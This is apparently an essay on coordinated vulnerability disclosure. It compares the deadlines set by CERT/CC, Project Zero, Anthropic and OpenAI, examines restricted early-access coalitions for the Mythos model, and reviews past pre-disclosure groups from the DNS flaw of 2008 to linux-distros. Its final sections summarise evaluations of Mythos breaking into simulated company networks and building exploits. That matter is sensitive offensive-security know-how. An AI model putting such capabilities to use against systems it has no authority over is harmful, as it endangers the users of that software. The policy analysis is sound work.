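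Anthropic sends large batches of reports to a project only after trying to agree on a pace with its maintainers. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before it is sent. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover findings that nobody has reviewed, such as those from its free scanner for open-source projects.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publication. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor is unreachable, or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. It may also pass the information to government agencies. A vendor therefore knows that OpenAI might publish but has no deadline to meet, which should weaken the incentive that Arora, Telang and Xu described.

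| | Deadline after the report | If the vendor patches first | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Same date | Earlier for active attacks, later for repairs that require a new standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Same date | Active attacks, details already public, publication at the vendor's request, rare hardware cases |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Full details generally 45 days after the patch | 14 more days on request; 7 days in total for active attacks |
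| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for others | Full details generally 30 days after the patch | 14 more days on request; 7 days in total for active attacks, with 7 more possible |
| OpenAI | None | Usually publishes with the vendor's consent | Can publish without consent if the vendor fails to act or attacks are under way |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether disclosure deadlines should depend on a flaw's severity. Silvanovich points out that attackers can discover a minor flaw as easily as a serious one, so she sets the same deadline for both. Anthropic's two deadlines make more sense if maintainers don't have time to fix everything, because they encourage maintainers to fix the most dangerous flaws first. The disagreement matters less in practice because Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity.

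The two organisations give much the same reasons for shortening their deadlines. Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, said older policies assumed that people wrote patches at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. It now believes both assumptions are wrong. In the economists' terms, models lower the cost C of a quick patch and raise the harm L of a slow one, both of which favour an earlier deadline.

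Limited public evidence suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that its reward programme for outside researchers receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is consistent with people using similar models to find the same flaws. But Google did not say how much the total number of reports had grown, so the chance that any one flaw has a second finder may have risen by much less. Anthropic also says it sees more rediscovery, but gives no rate.

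There is also reason to doubt that vendors are ready. As of early November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, gave repair times for 57 cases from 2026. Only 19 had taken 30 days or less. The true share is probably lower, because the slowest cases were still open and so not among the 57. The volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel typically needed less than a month, while most of Samsung's repairs took over two. Deadlines are meant to make vendors work faster, and they may do so.

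Maintainers with little money may not be able to meet a shorter deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned, in remarks quoted by ITPro, that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Some had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down its reports. A model may make each patch easier to write, but a volunteer who receives 40 reports still has to check 40 patches. Vendors told Project Zero they feared that some of them would stop trying if the deadline became impossible to meet, so Project Zero is shortening its deadline over more than a year. Anthropic is moving to 30 days in one step, though with more exceptions.

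### Restricting a finding and restricting a capability

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder of a flaw limits who knows about it for a set time. The convenor of an early-access coalition instead limits who can use the AI model that finds flaws, and sets no date for ending the restriction.

A browser maker that receives a vulnerability report learns about one flaw in its browser. Once the details are public, its competitors know as much about that flaw as it does. A browser maker with access to Mythos can search all its code, search it again after every change, and use what its staff learn about working with the model on the next product. Its advantage grows the longer access remains restricted. Early access also carries a greater risk, because someone who steals the model or misuses access to it can look for flaws in almost any program, whereas a leaked report endangers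 the users of only one.

In an ordinary CVD case, the finder reports the flaw to whoever can repair it, so there is rarely a choice about whom to tell. A small volunteer project gets its report on the same grounds as Microsoft. Judgement is needed only when a coordinator informs others as well, as CERT/CC does with operators of critical infrastructure. Admission to an early-access coalition always depends on judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide which organisations are important and trustworthy enough to join, and owning badly flawed software does not by itself entitle an organisation to use the model.

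In coordinated disclosure, a finding stays secret until a known date, or until the vendor patches the flaw or somebody else reveals it, if either happens sooner. With early access, a capability stays restricted until the convenor decides to release the model or another developer releases one as good. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic said it would offer Mythos-class models generally once it had developed much stronger safeguards. It could hardly have named a date, since it did not know when the safeguards would work or what its rivals would do. But without one, a company outside the coalition could not plan for the release as a vendor plans for a 90-day disclosure deadline.

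Outsiders can check more under CVD than under early access. Since July 2025, as Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero has named the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without describing the flaw. On 3 November 2026, anyone could see that it had sent Apple nine reports on 30 October, all due for publication on 28 January, and that vendors had missed the deadline on six flaws, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. This gives outsiders no legal rights. OpenAI states that nobody may rely on its policy, and Anthropic only "aims" to meet its dates. But a customer can still compare the published rule with what happened and complain. Glasswing's public reports have mostly contained totals for members as a group, and a customer cannot tell from those totals whether anyone has examined a particular product.

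Under CVD, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if few other people can find it in that time. While Mythos was ahead of every other model, a flaw that only Mythos could find was fairly safe to keep secret. As comparable models spread, attackers can rediscover flaws still awaiting patches, including those that coalition members found months earlier. The shorter deadlines that Google and Anthropic adopted in November reflect this risk. A convenor can keep its members' findings secret only for about as long as it and its rivals keep such models from attackers.

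### One flaw, followed by date

Suppose Anthropic finds a high-severity flaw in an open-source component and reports it to the maintainer on 7 January 2027 (day 0). Nobody is exploiting the flaw. The deadline is 6 February (day 30).

If the maintainer releases a patch on day 20, 27 January, two parts of the policy give different dates. Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days or once there is a patch, whichever comes first, which would be 27 January. It also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which would be 26 February. VulnCheck, a security company, criticised the same two clauses in the earlier policy as contradictory. The most likely reading is that Anthropic would reveal the flaw's existence and the affected versions in January, then explain exactly how the flaw works in February. It could publish that explanation earlier if others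 had already published the details, or later if the component was unusually widely used.

If there were no patch, Anthropic would publish on 6 February. A maintainer who was close to finishing could ask for the 14-day extension, to 20 February. Anthropic does not specify how much it would reveal about a flaw that still has no patch. If it published everything, a full description would become public 20 days earlier for the unpatched component than for the patched one. That would be harsh on users, who cannot control how quickly the maintainer works, but the threat of publication presses maintainers to meet the deadline.

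If the maintainer has not replied by day 15, 22 January, Anthropic aims to take the case to an outside coordinator. The publication date stays at 6 February, because the extension for maintainers who are making progress does not apply. The coordinator would have 15 days to find someone who can write a patch. CERT/CC would normally allow 45 days from its first attempt to contact the maintainer, or until 8 March if it made that attempt on 22 January. CERT/CC can negotiate the date with the reporter, so it and Anthropic would have to agree on which timetable to follow.

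The publication date also depends on who found the flaw. If someone had reported it to CERT/CC on 7 January, publication would be due on 21 February. Project Zero would publish on 7 April, assuming that its shorter February deadline applies only to new reports. OpenAI would have no set date.

### When a coalition member finds it

Now suppose that the finder is a coalition member that makes network equipment. It runs the model on 7 January and finds the flaw in code that it wrote and only it uses. The company is both finder and vendor, so it has nobody to report to. Although the title of Anthropic's disclosure policy refers to "Claude-discovered" flaws, the policy covers those that Anthropic discovers, so it does not apply here. No outsider has set a date T, so the company decides when to release a patch by weighing the cost against its own share of the harm. It could release one in a week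 or in a year. Since September 2026, European law has required manufacturers to report flaws under active attack, but attackers have not found this one.

The company still has reason to fix the flaw quickly, because another researcher might report it and set a deadline, or an attacker might find it. Both are less likely while few people have a comparable model, so the more effectively the convenor restricts access, the less pressure members are under to use their head start. A convenor could restore some of that pressure by requiring members to patch serious flaws within a set time, but the published terms of Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program contain no such requirement.

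The case is harder if the flaw is in an open-source component that the company's rivals also use. Under CVD custom, the finder should tell the maintainer, but Anthropic's rules are less clear about whether a member must. As of October 2026, members may work on their own code and products, or carry out independent research that follows the usual disclosure practices. A component that the company ships in its equipment but did not write could fall into either category, and only the second has a disclosure condition. The company could therefore fix its own copy without telling anyone and arguably stay within the rules.

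Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Glasswing members originally had to keep findings inside the programme. Taken literally, that rule would have stopped a member from warning an outside maintainer, which is the first step in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of any non-disclosure agreement before they report a flaw. In May, Anthropic told members that they could share findings with maintainers, regulators, industry groups or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes this change as consistent with what financial regulators had been asking for in private. The new terms still let each member decide whether to share a finding, and the standards applied only to how it did so.

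Reporting to the maintainer would also leave the rivals at a disadvantage. If the company reports the flaw on 7 January and the maintainer patches it on 27 January, the company can have its own update ready that morning. Its rivals would only start work that day, when attackers could also begin studying the patch. To avoid this, the maintainer or a coordinator could warn all the affected vendors in advance, as described in FIRST's guidelines, but this requires knowing who they are and persuading them to keep the flaw secret. A second member might also find the same flaw and report it with a different deadline. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with each project, but a maintainer may be hearing from several members at once, and Anthropic's policy does not bind the others.

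The software industry has begun to build a shared channel for such reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that in June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects with a standard approach to disclosure. Its roughly 20 founding members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared team could notice when two companies report the same flaw, set a single disclosure date and warn other vendors that use the component. It could not do this if the company that found the flaw fixed it only in its own copy and told no one.

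## Earlier groups that received warnings before the public

A shared response team such as Akrites has to tell several competing companies about the same flaw and keep them all quiet until their patches are ready. Six attempts by the software industry to do this between 2008 and 2026 left enough records to compare. Three were groups that each formed for a single emergency, one is a programme that Microsoft runs on its own terms, and two are mailing lists with published rules.

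### The DNS flaw of 2008

The domain name system (DNS) converts a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a machine. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered an easy way to insert false answers into DNS, which could send the bank's customers to a fake site. An attacker could also reroute a company's network traffic and capture its email (Securosis, 2008). The flaw was in the design of DNS, so products from many makers shared it.

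Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, a veteran DNS engineer. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, the two men secretly gathered DNS experts, US government staff and engineers from manufacturers such as Cisco and Microsoft.

According to CERT's slides (2008), its first contact was on 19 March and the meeting took place at Microsoft's offices on 31 March. CERT then contacted more vendors, first with a survey that left out technical details, to find out who wrote their own DNS software, and then with a full description and a timetable. It contacted roughly 150 vendors. Securosis reported that they agreed to release their patches on the same day so that no early patch would reveal the flaw.

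The patches appeared on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until 6 August, which would have given operators 29 days to install the patches. DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, records that he briefed some sceptical colleagues in confidence on 9 July. On 21 July, only 13 days after the patches appeared, someone else published a nearly correct guess about the flaw on a blog, and a post by the security company Matasano confirmed it. CircleID (2008) lists a US government warning about exploit code on 24 July and possible first attacks on 28 July.

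Keeping 150 vendors quiet until July was an achievement. The details were harder to protect once security researchers knew a flaw existed and had patches to study. The group was formed only for this flaw, and it seems to have left no rule about who should be told of the next one.

### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives antivirus and firewall companies early details of flaws. These companies cannot repair Windows, but they can prepare to block attacks on it while customers install Microsoft's patches. Microsoft chooses the members. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically receive the details two weeks before the monthly patch release, according to *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025).

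Information from the programme leaked in 2012, when attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared online. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that they compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. Digital Watch's *Microsoft limits certain companies’ access to the SharePoint early warning system* describes concerns that a member of MAPP, Microsoft's early warning program, had used the warnings to attack. There is little public evidence for this. SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System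 Access* noted that Microsoft had released no further details of its investigation and had not named the companies it restricted.

A Microsoft spokesman said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) that the company had limited its early warnings in July. The limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. These members used to receive proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of the attack, but now get only a general written description (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). This code is the most useful thing a defender can have for checking that its product blocks an attack, but an attacker could also use it with little further work.

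In 2012 Microsoft punished one company for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The 2025 rule covers every company whose government can compel it to break that agreement, even if it never has. This is unfair to honest firms in those countries, but a confidentiality agreement with Microsoft does not release them from their duty to obey the law.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source component that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. In 2014 two groups independently found a flaw in it, later called Heartbleed, that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory. The fragments could contain passwords or the private keys that prove a website is genuine.

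Google found the Heartbleed flaw on or before 21 March and told OpenSSL on 1 April, according to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary of a Sydney Morning Herald investigation. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it on 3 April and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre. OpenSSL published its patch on 7 April, two days earlier than planned. The flaw had stayed secret for at least 17 days after Google found it and for six days after Google told OpenSSL.

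Nobody was in charge of deciding who should know about Heartbleed before the public. Facebook and two companies that deliver web pages for others, Akamai and Cloudflare, heard early. Amazon Web Services, Twitter, Yahoo, Cisco and the Linux distribution Ubuntu did not, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, learned on the evening of 6 April through its connections at OpenSSL. It emailed other distributions early the next day, and those that replied got a few hours' notice. A day after publication, specialists on a public mailing list were still trying to work out who had told Cloudflare, in a thread that includes Perez (2014), *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*.

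Open-source projects normally warn a closed list of vendors about a flaw so that all the vendors can have patches ready at the same time. eWeek reported that this did not happen with Heartbleed, and that Google and Cloudflare had patched their own systems before the public notice.

It was reasonable to warn the delivery networks early. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher quoted in The Verge Today's *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret*, argued that they needed a head start because an attacker could steal a server's private key without leaving any sign. Each delivery network also handles traffic for many websites, so warning one protects many people. The same argument would also have applied to Amazon and Yahoo, but they got no early warning and had to start work at the same time as the attackers.

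On 24 April the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which 12 large companies would help pay developers working on OpenSSL and similar projects. eWeek's *Heartbleed saga continues* lists Amazon and Cisco among the backers.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are processor flaws that allow a malicious program to read memory it should not have access to. Researchers at Google, universities and other companies found them independently. To fix them, makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services had to work in secret at the same time. SecurityWeek reported that the affected vendors first learned of the flaws in June 2017 and planned to disclose them on 9 January 2018. They moved the date to 3 January after outside experts noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw. The embargo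 lasted more than six months, at least twice Google's usual 90 days.

On 24 January, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Raise Questions About Disclosure of CPU Flaws*, they asked who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had told CERT/CC and US-CERT (the government's cyber-response team), and how the embargo had affected critical infrastructure and technology companies outside the group.

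Intel did not tell US-CERT about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws until they were public, according to replies covered in ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government* reported that Intel said this was because hackers had not yet exploited the flaws. SC Magazine's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal* reported that Intel also argued it had followed the industry's normal practice of protecting users until a fix exists.

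Intel's position was consistent with the standards of coordinated disclosure, since the government could not repair Intel's chips. But the government runs a very large number of computers and has to test updates before installing them. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) notes that updates for the two flaws were crashing some State Department machines. If Intel had told CERT/CC, the centre could have warned operators of critical infrastructure.

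The chairmen of the House committee and the Senate Commerce Committee later wrote to CERT/CC as well. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, they were worried about coordinated disclosure in general and about imprecise language that could give companies and users false confidence. The letters made companies explain themselves in public but did not require them to tell the government sooner next time.

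### Xen's pre-disclosure list

Xen is an open-source program that lets one physical machine run many separate virtual machines. Cloud companies use it to rent parts of the same computer to different customers, so a flaw in Xen can let one customer interfere with another. Since April 2012 the project has kept a list of organisations that it warns about flaws before it tells the public.

Under the Xen Project's *Security policy*, the security team normally takes a working week to prepare a notice and patches for a flaw. It then sends them to the list of those warned early and publishes them two working weeks later. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team publishes immediately.

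Four kinds of organisation qualify for early warnings about Xen vulnerabilities: public hosting providers, vendors of Xen-based systems, distributors of operating systems that support Xen, and large users with roughly 300,000 or more guest virtual machines. Small providers and volunteer projects can qualify if their service is genuine. In the policy's examples, a project with two or three developers who each work three or four hours a week would very probably be accepted, but one person working a few hours a month probably would not.

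Applicants write to a public mailing list with links to evidence, such as their prices and their instructions for reporting a flaw. The security team announces its decision on the same list. It may not accept an incomplete application, and a rejected applicant can appeal through the project's governance process. The names of the roughly 75 members are public.

The hardest dispute was over whether members of the early-warning list could install a patch on their own systems before the embargo ended. It arose in 2012 in the discussion *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, which covered whether large users should be on the list in their own right so that they could patch early. Early installation is clearly better for the customers of a cloud company on the list, who would otherwise remain exposed even though the company had a patch. It may be worse for the customers of a company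 outside the list, because a patched system can behave differently and give an attacker clues while those customers still have no patch.

During the 2012 case, one member pressed the flaw's discoverer to ask for a longer embargo, and the security team felt obliged to agree. Someone proposed that the list's members decide such questions by consensus. George Dunlap of Citrix, which built products on Xen, saw a problem with this because a longer embargo helps providers. Members already have the patch and can use the extra time to prepare, so they lose little by waiting.

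The rules were still unclear in autumn 2014, when the flaw XSA-108 forced Amazon, Rackspace and IBM's SoftLayer to restart their public clouds. eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure* described the repair as orderly, with little or no risk to users. Between 26 September and 1 October, the Xen Project added 27 organisations to its early-warning list, including SoftLayer on 29 September. The project's security team had to decide as it went along what members could share, install and tell their customers. It published its answers in Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* and asked the community to write clearer rules, because the team's job was to apply the policy, not set it.

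The community approved new rules on 11 February 2015. Xen Project explained that every advance notice now states whether members may install the patch early. They normally may, even on machines that outsiders use. The team restricts this only when the patch would change a system's behaviour in a way that could reveal the flaw. A member that has to restart customers' machines may tell them only that the reason is security, and give the notice's number and publication date.

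The 2015 rules also let members share fixes and analysis with one another. The reason, given in an earlier Xen Project (2014) proposal, was that providers that buy their version of Xen from a supplier should have the same chance to test a patch during the embargo as those that maintain their own. The project took longer to address the pressure on discoverers. It changed its rules on embargo control in January 2026, and the security team now has the final say over late changes to the embargo date once the list has received the notice.

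### The linux-distros list

Linux reaches most users through distributions, which package the core system with thousands of other programs and must each prepare their own updates. Openwall, a security project, runs a private mailing list called linux-distros to help them coordinate those updates. Its members include 21 distributions, some from volunteers (Debian, Arch) and others from companies such as Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft. A companion list adds FreeBSD and a few other non-Linux systems.

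Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes to 14 days, with less than seven preferred. After the embargo, whoever reported the flaw must publicly post enough detail for non-members to fix it too. Members can use the information for almost nothing except preparing their own updates. They may install protective changes early only in rare, extreme cases, on the infrastructure most essential to their users' security, and the changes must reveal as little as possible. Red Hat's list member cannot share the information with the rest of Red Hat. A member that leaks information must urgently inform the list and the reporter, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

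An applicant needs a public record, going back at least a year, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of the flaws becoming public, because a slow distribution would waste the warning. It must also have users outside its own organisation. A company that runs Linux on a million machines but doesn't distribute it would therefore be ineligible, whereas Xen would admit a user of that size. Members also share the work. When the policy was published, Ubuntu was mainly responsible for testing proposed patches and Amazon for watching public channels for leaks.

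Openwall publicly discusses applications to join its linux-distros list. In January 2014, an outsider asked to join because he wanted early reports of flaws in the Linux kernel (rf, 2014, *linux-distros membership*). The list's organiser replied in detail that the outsider was overestimating how much membership would help someone interested only in the kernel. The reply was discouraging, but the outsider could read the reasons and dispute them.

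The list publishes statistics on its own performance. By Openwall's count, it handled 79 reports in 2025, with an average embargo of 6.95 days. From January to October 2026, it handled 139, with an average of 8.62 days (Openwall, 2026). A few long cases raised the average, while the median was just under seven days in both years. Nine of the 139 reports took more than 15 days to reach Openwall's public list, but two of those flaws had become public elsewhere within the limit. The longest case lasted almost 58 days and involved a report whose eventual public title included "AI slop". Real flaws sometimes exceed the limit too. One in Linux was due for publication on 31 March but appeared on 7 May.

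Other embargoes ended early. On 7 May 2026 a researcher told the list about Dirty Frag, a flaw that gave ordinary users full control of most Linux systems, and asked for a five-day embargo. It ended in four hours because someone outside the list had noticed the fix in the kernel's public code and understood what it was for. A week later, the embargo on another Linux flaw lasted less than four hours instead of the planned five days or so.

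Kernel developers like to publish security fixes without drawing attention to their purpose, but the list normally considers a vulnerability public once its fix is published. The list relaxed its rules in 2023 to accommodate them, and Tarreau (2023) recorded the change in the kernel's own instructions, *Documentation*. Dirty Frag shows the risk of that compromise, and the risk grows as models get better at recognising security fixes.

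Some maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who handles reports for the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to give up on secrecy. Coopersmith (2026) replied that other projects receiving similarly large numbers of reports, including the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. According to GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, the kernel project later began disclosing reports immediately if they seemed to come from AI. GNOME thought this too extreme and too hard on maintainers, and cut its own disclosure deadline to 30 days.

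In practice, most of them have kept using embargoes. OpenStack was still reporting flaws to the linux-distros list in October, typically one or two weeks before making them public. The distributions that had a few hours to prepare for Heartbleed now get about 14 days' warning from OpenSSL through the list, the longest period its rules allow.

### The six cases compared

| | Who knew early | Who chose them | How long secrecy lasted | How it ended | What changed |
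|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | Experts at a meeting, then about 150 vendors | Kaminsky and Vixie, then CERT | 99 days from the meeting to the patches; 13 more for the details | Patches on the planned day; a correct public guess at the details | No standing rule |
| Microsoft's MAPP | Security software companies | Microsoft | Usually about two weeks | Monthly patch release; a leak in 2012 and a suspected one in 2025 | One expulsion in 2012; no demonstration code for some countries from July 2025 |
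| Heartbleed, 2014 | Google, Codenomicon, Cloudflare, Akamai, Facebook, a few distributions | Finders and their contacts | At least 17 days from discovery; 6 from the report to OpenSSL | Publication two days early, after a second discovery | Funding for OpenSSL; about 14 days' notice to distributions by 2026 |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Makers of chips and operating systems, large cloud companies | Finders and the companies they told | More than six months | Outsiders noticed the patches; publication six days early | Questions from Congress, but no new duty |
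| Xen's list | About 75 hosts, vendors, distributors and large users | Xen's security team, under public criteria | Usually two working weeks | Publication on an agreed date, or at once if attacks begin | Early installation normally allowed from 2015; team controls late date changes |
| linux-distros | 21 distributions, plus a few other systems | Openwall, after public discussion under public criteria | Median 6.7 days in 2026; 14-day limit | Compulsory public notice; sometimes early exposure | Exception for some public kernel repairs, 2023 |

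People who run such lists expect leaks to become more likely as membership grows. Suppose each of n members has the same independent chance p of leaking a given secret. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a list of 20 members has an 18% chance of a leak, Xen's list of 75 has a 53% chance, and a list of 150 has a 78% chance. A Xen representative told eWeek that the traditional advice is to keep the list as small as possible.

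These six cases support the arithmetic only loosely. About 150 vendors kept the DNS flaw quiet until their patches were ready, which would be surprising if p were close to 1%. Heartbleed's much smaller group lost control of the timetable within a week. The 2012 MAPP leak is the only case in which a member clearly gave the secret away. In the others, outsiders found the flaw themselves, guessed it from hints or noticed somebody repairing it. Larger groups still carry more risk because more companies preparing patches leave more traces, but a convenor also has to consider how visible the repairs are.

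Early warning tends to favour large companies, because they have friends at the relevant projects, as Red Hat did, and serve so many people that telling them first is easy to justify. When Heartbleed became public, Cloudflare could tell its customers that they were safe, while Yahoo was still exposed. These accounts don't measure how much business anyone won this way. But a hosting company outside Xen's list had to start patching on the day attackers could read the notice, and its customers could see that Amazon had already finished. Linux-distros limits this advantage by keeping the embargo short and mostly forbidding members to protect themselves early. Xen accepts a larger advantage for members so that their customers are protected sooner.

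Published criteria gave excluded companies grounds to challenge a decision. Yahoo could complain about being left out of the early warnings about Heartbleed, but it had no broken rule to cite. A small hosting company could apply to join Xen's list by sending its price page and security contact, and could appeal if the team refused. Many applied in 2014 during an embargo, when adding members carried the greatest risk of a leak. Afterwards Xen Project had to ask its community how to handle such applications. A list open to anyone qualified is fairer than one limited to personal contacts, but it will also be larger.

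### Where the comparison with AI coalitions fails

All six groups shared information about particular flaws, while members of an early-access coalition share a tool that finds new ones. A company on Xen's list receives a description of the flaw and a patch that someone else has written, and needs staff who can test and install it. A company with access to Mythos has to search its code, discard false alarms and write repairs, so two members with the same access may get very different amounts of protection from it.

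Access to a model is easier to take back than information. Microsoft can leave a MAPP member out next month, but the member keeps what it learned from any attack demonstration it has already received. Anthropic can end a member's access to its model, and monitoring like Anthropic's might have made a misbehaving MAPP member easier to catch. Neither measure takes away what a member knows about flaws it has already found.

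The lists can also easily restore equality between members and outsiders by publishing the flaw and the patch. For a coalition, the only equivalent is to release the model more widely. A 14-day limit on access would make little sense because it would stop the defenders' searches without giving outsiders anything.

The older disclosure rules still work for flaws found with the new models. Three Glasswing partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have teams on the linux-distros mailing list. If one of them uses Mythos to find a flaw in a Linux component and reports it to the list, the other distributions hear at the same time and the public hears within about two weeks.

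## The argument for giving some defenders a head start

The linux-distros rules get a finding to everyone who needs it within about two weeks, but the tool that produced the finding stays with a few companies. The case for leaving it there has five premises, which can be pieced together from Anthropic's announcements:

1. The model finds flaws that attackers cannot yet find.
2. Attackers will have a similar capability within months.
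3. Until then, the convenor can keep the model away from them.
4. The members' software includes much of what everyone else depends on.
5. The head start lasts long enough for members to repair what they find.

If all five premises are true, early access for a few organisations reduces total harm, including harm to people who have never heard of the coalition. One false premise can be enough to make the argument fail. For example, if a model leaks to attackers on its first day, defenders get no head start, however good the model is at finding flaws.

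The idea is older than Mythos. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer lets people use an AI system through an interface it controls instead of publishing the system for anyone to copy. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who make them, but it can still offer everyone the same terms. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, went further and argued for "differential access", meaning that developers should give defenders better security tools than attackers can get. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, vet the users of riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few trusted defenders. Glasswing in April was close to the strictest of these options, while Anthropic's October tiers are closer to the middle one.

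### What Mythos could do that other models could not

In April the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on exercises in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, according to the institute's summary. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

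The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was guarding it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

These tests mostly measure attacking, whereas the premise is about finding flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 sets of security tests, most of which involve building exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch knew of no public test for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Glasswing's members reported many more flaws once they had Mythos, but they were also spending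 far more on the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

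Two security companies tried to reproduce Anthropic's showcase findings with models that anyone could use. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the trial at AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding flaws. AISLE's staff gave eight models the function that contained a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, told them where its input came from, and asked each for a security assessment. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully identified the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another's assessment described the code as robust.

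These models had a large advantage over Mythos, because somebody had already picked out the right function from an entire operating system. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to the many commentators who cited AISLE's trial. Fort had acknowledged this limitation, describing the tests as narrower than a search of a whole codebase.

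A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE tried six models on both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw every time in the unrepaired code, but only one was right every time about the repaired code, and three were wrong every time. A model that calls everything vulnerable would have passed the original test, but on a real codebase it would produce more false alarms than the maintainers could handle.

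The other company tested under more realistic conditions. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent, a program that lets a model work through a task with tools. The system made many attempts in parallel, then discarded weak findings in a second pass. This is better evidence that patient users of public models can do serious vulnerability research. But both models were leading commercial ones, so The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* went too far in reporting that even small, openly available models could reproduce most of the analyses.

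So the first premise should be that Mythos Preview was well ahead at turning flaws into attacks, and probably somewhat ahead at finding flaws cheaply and reliably in large programs. This still favours restricting access. An attacker needs an exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one, so withholding the model hinders attackers more than defenders. Defenders still lose something, because building an exploit is a good way to check that a suspected flaw is real. That is partly why Mythos raised so few false alarms.

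### How soon attackers could catch up

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It warned that they could release these models without safeguards against misuse.

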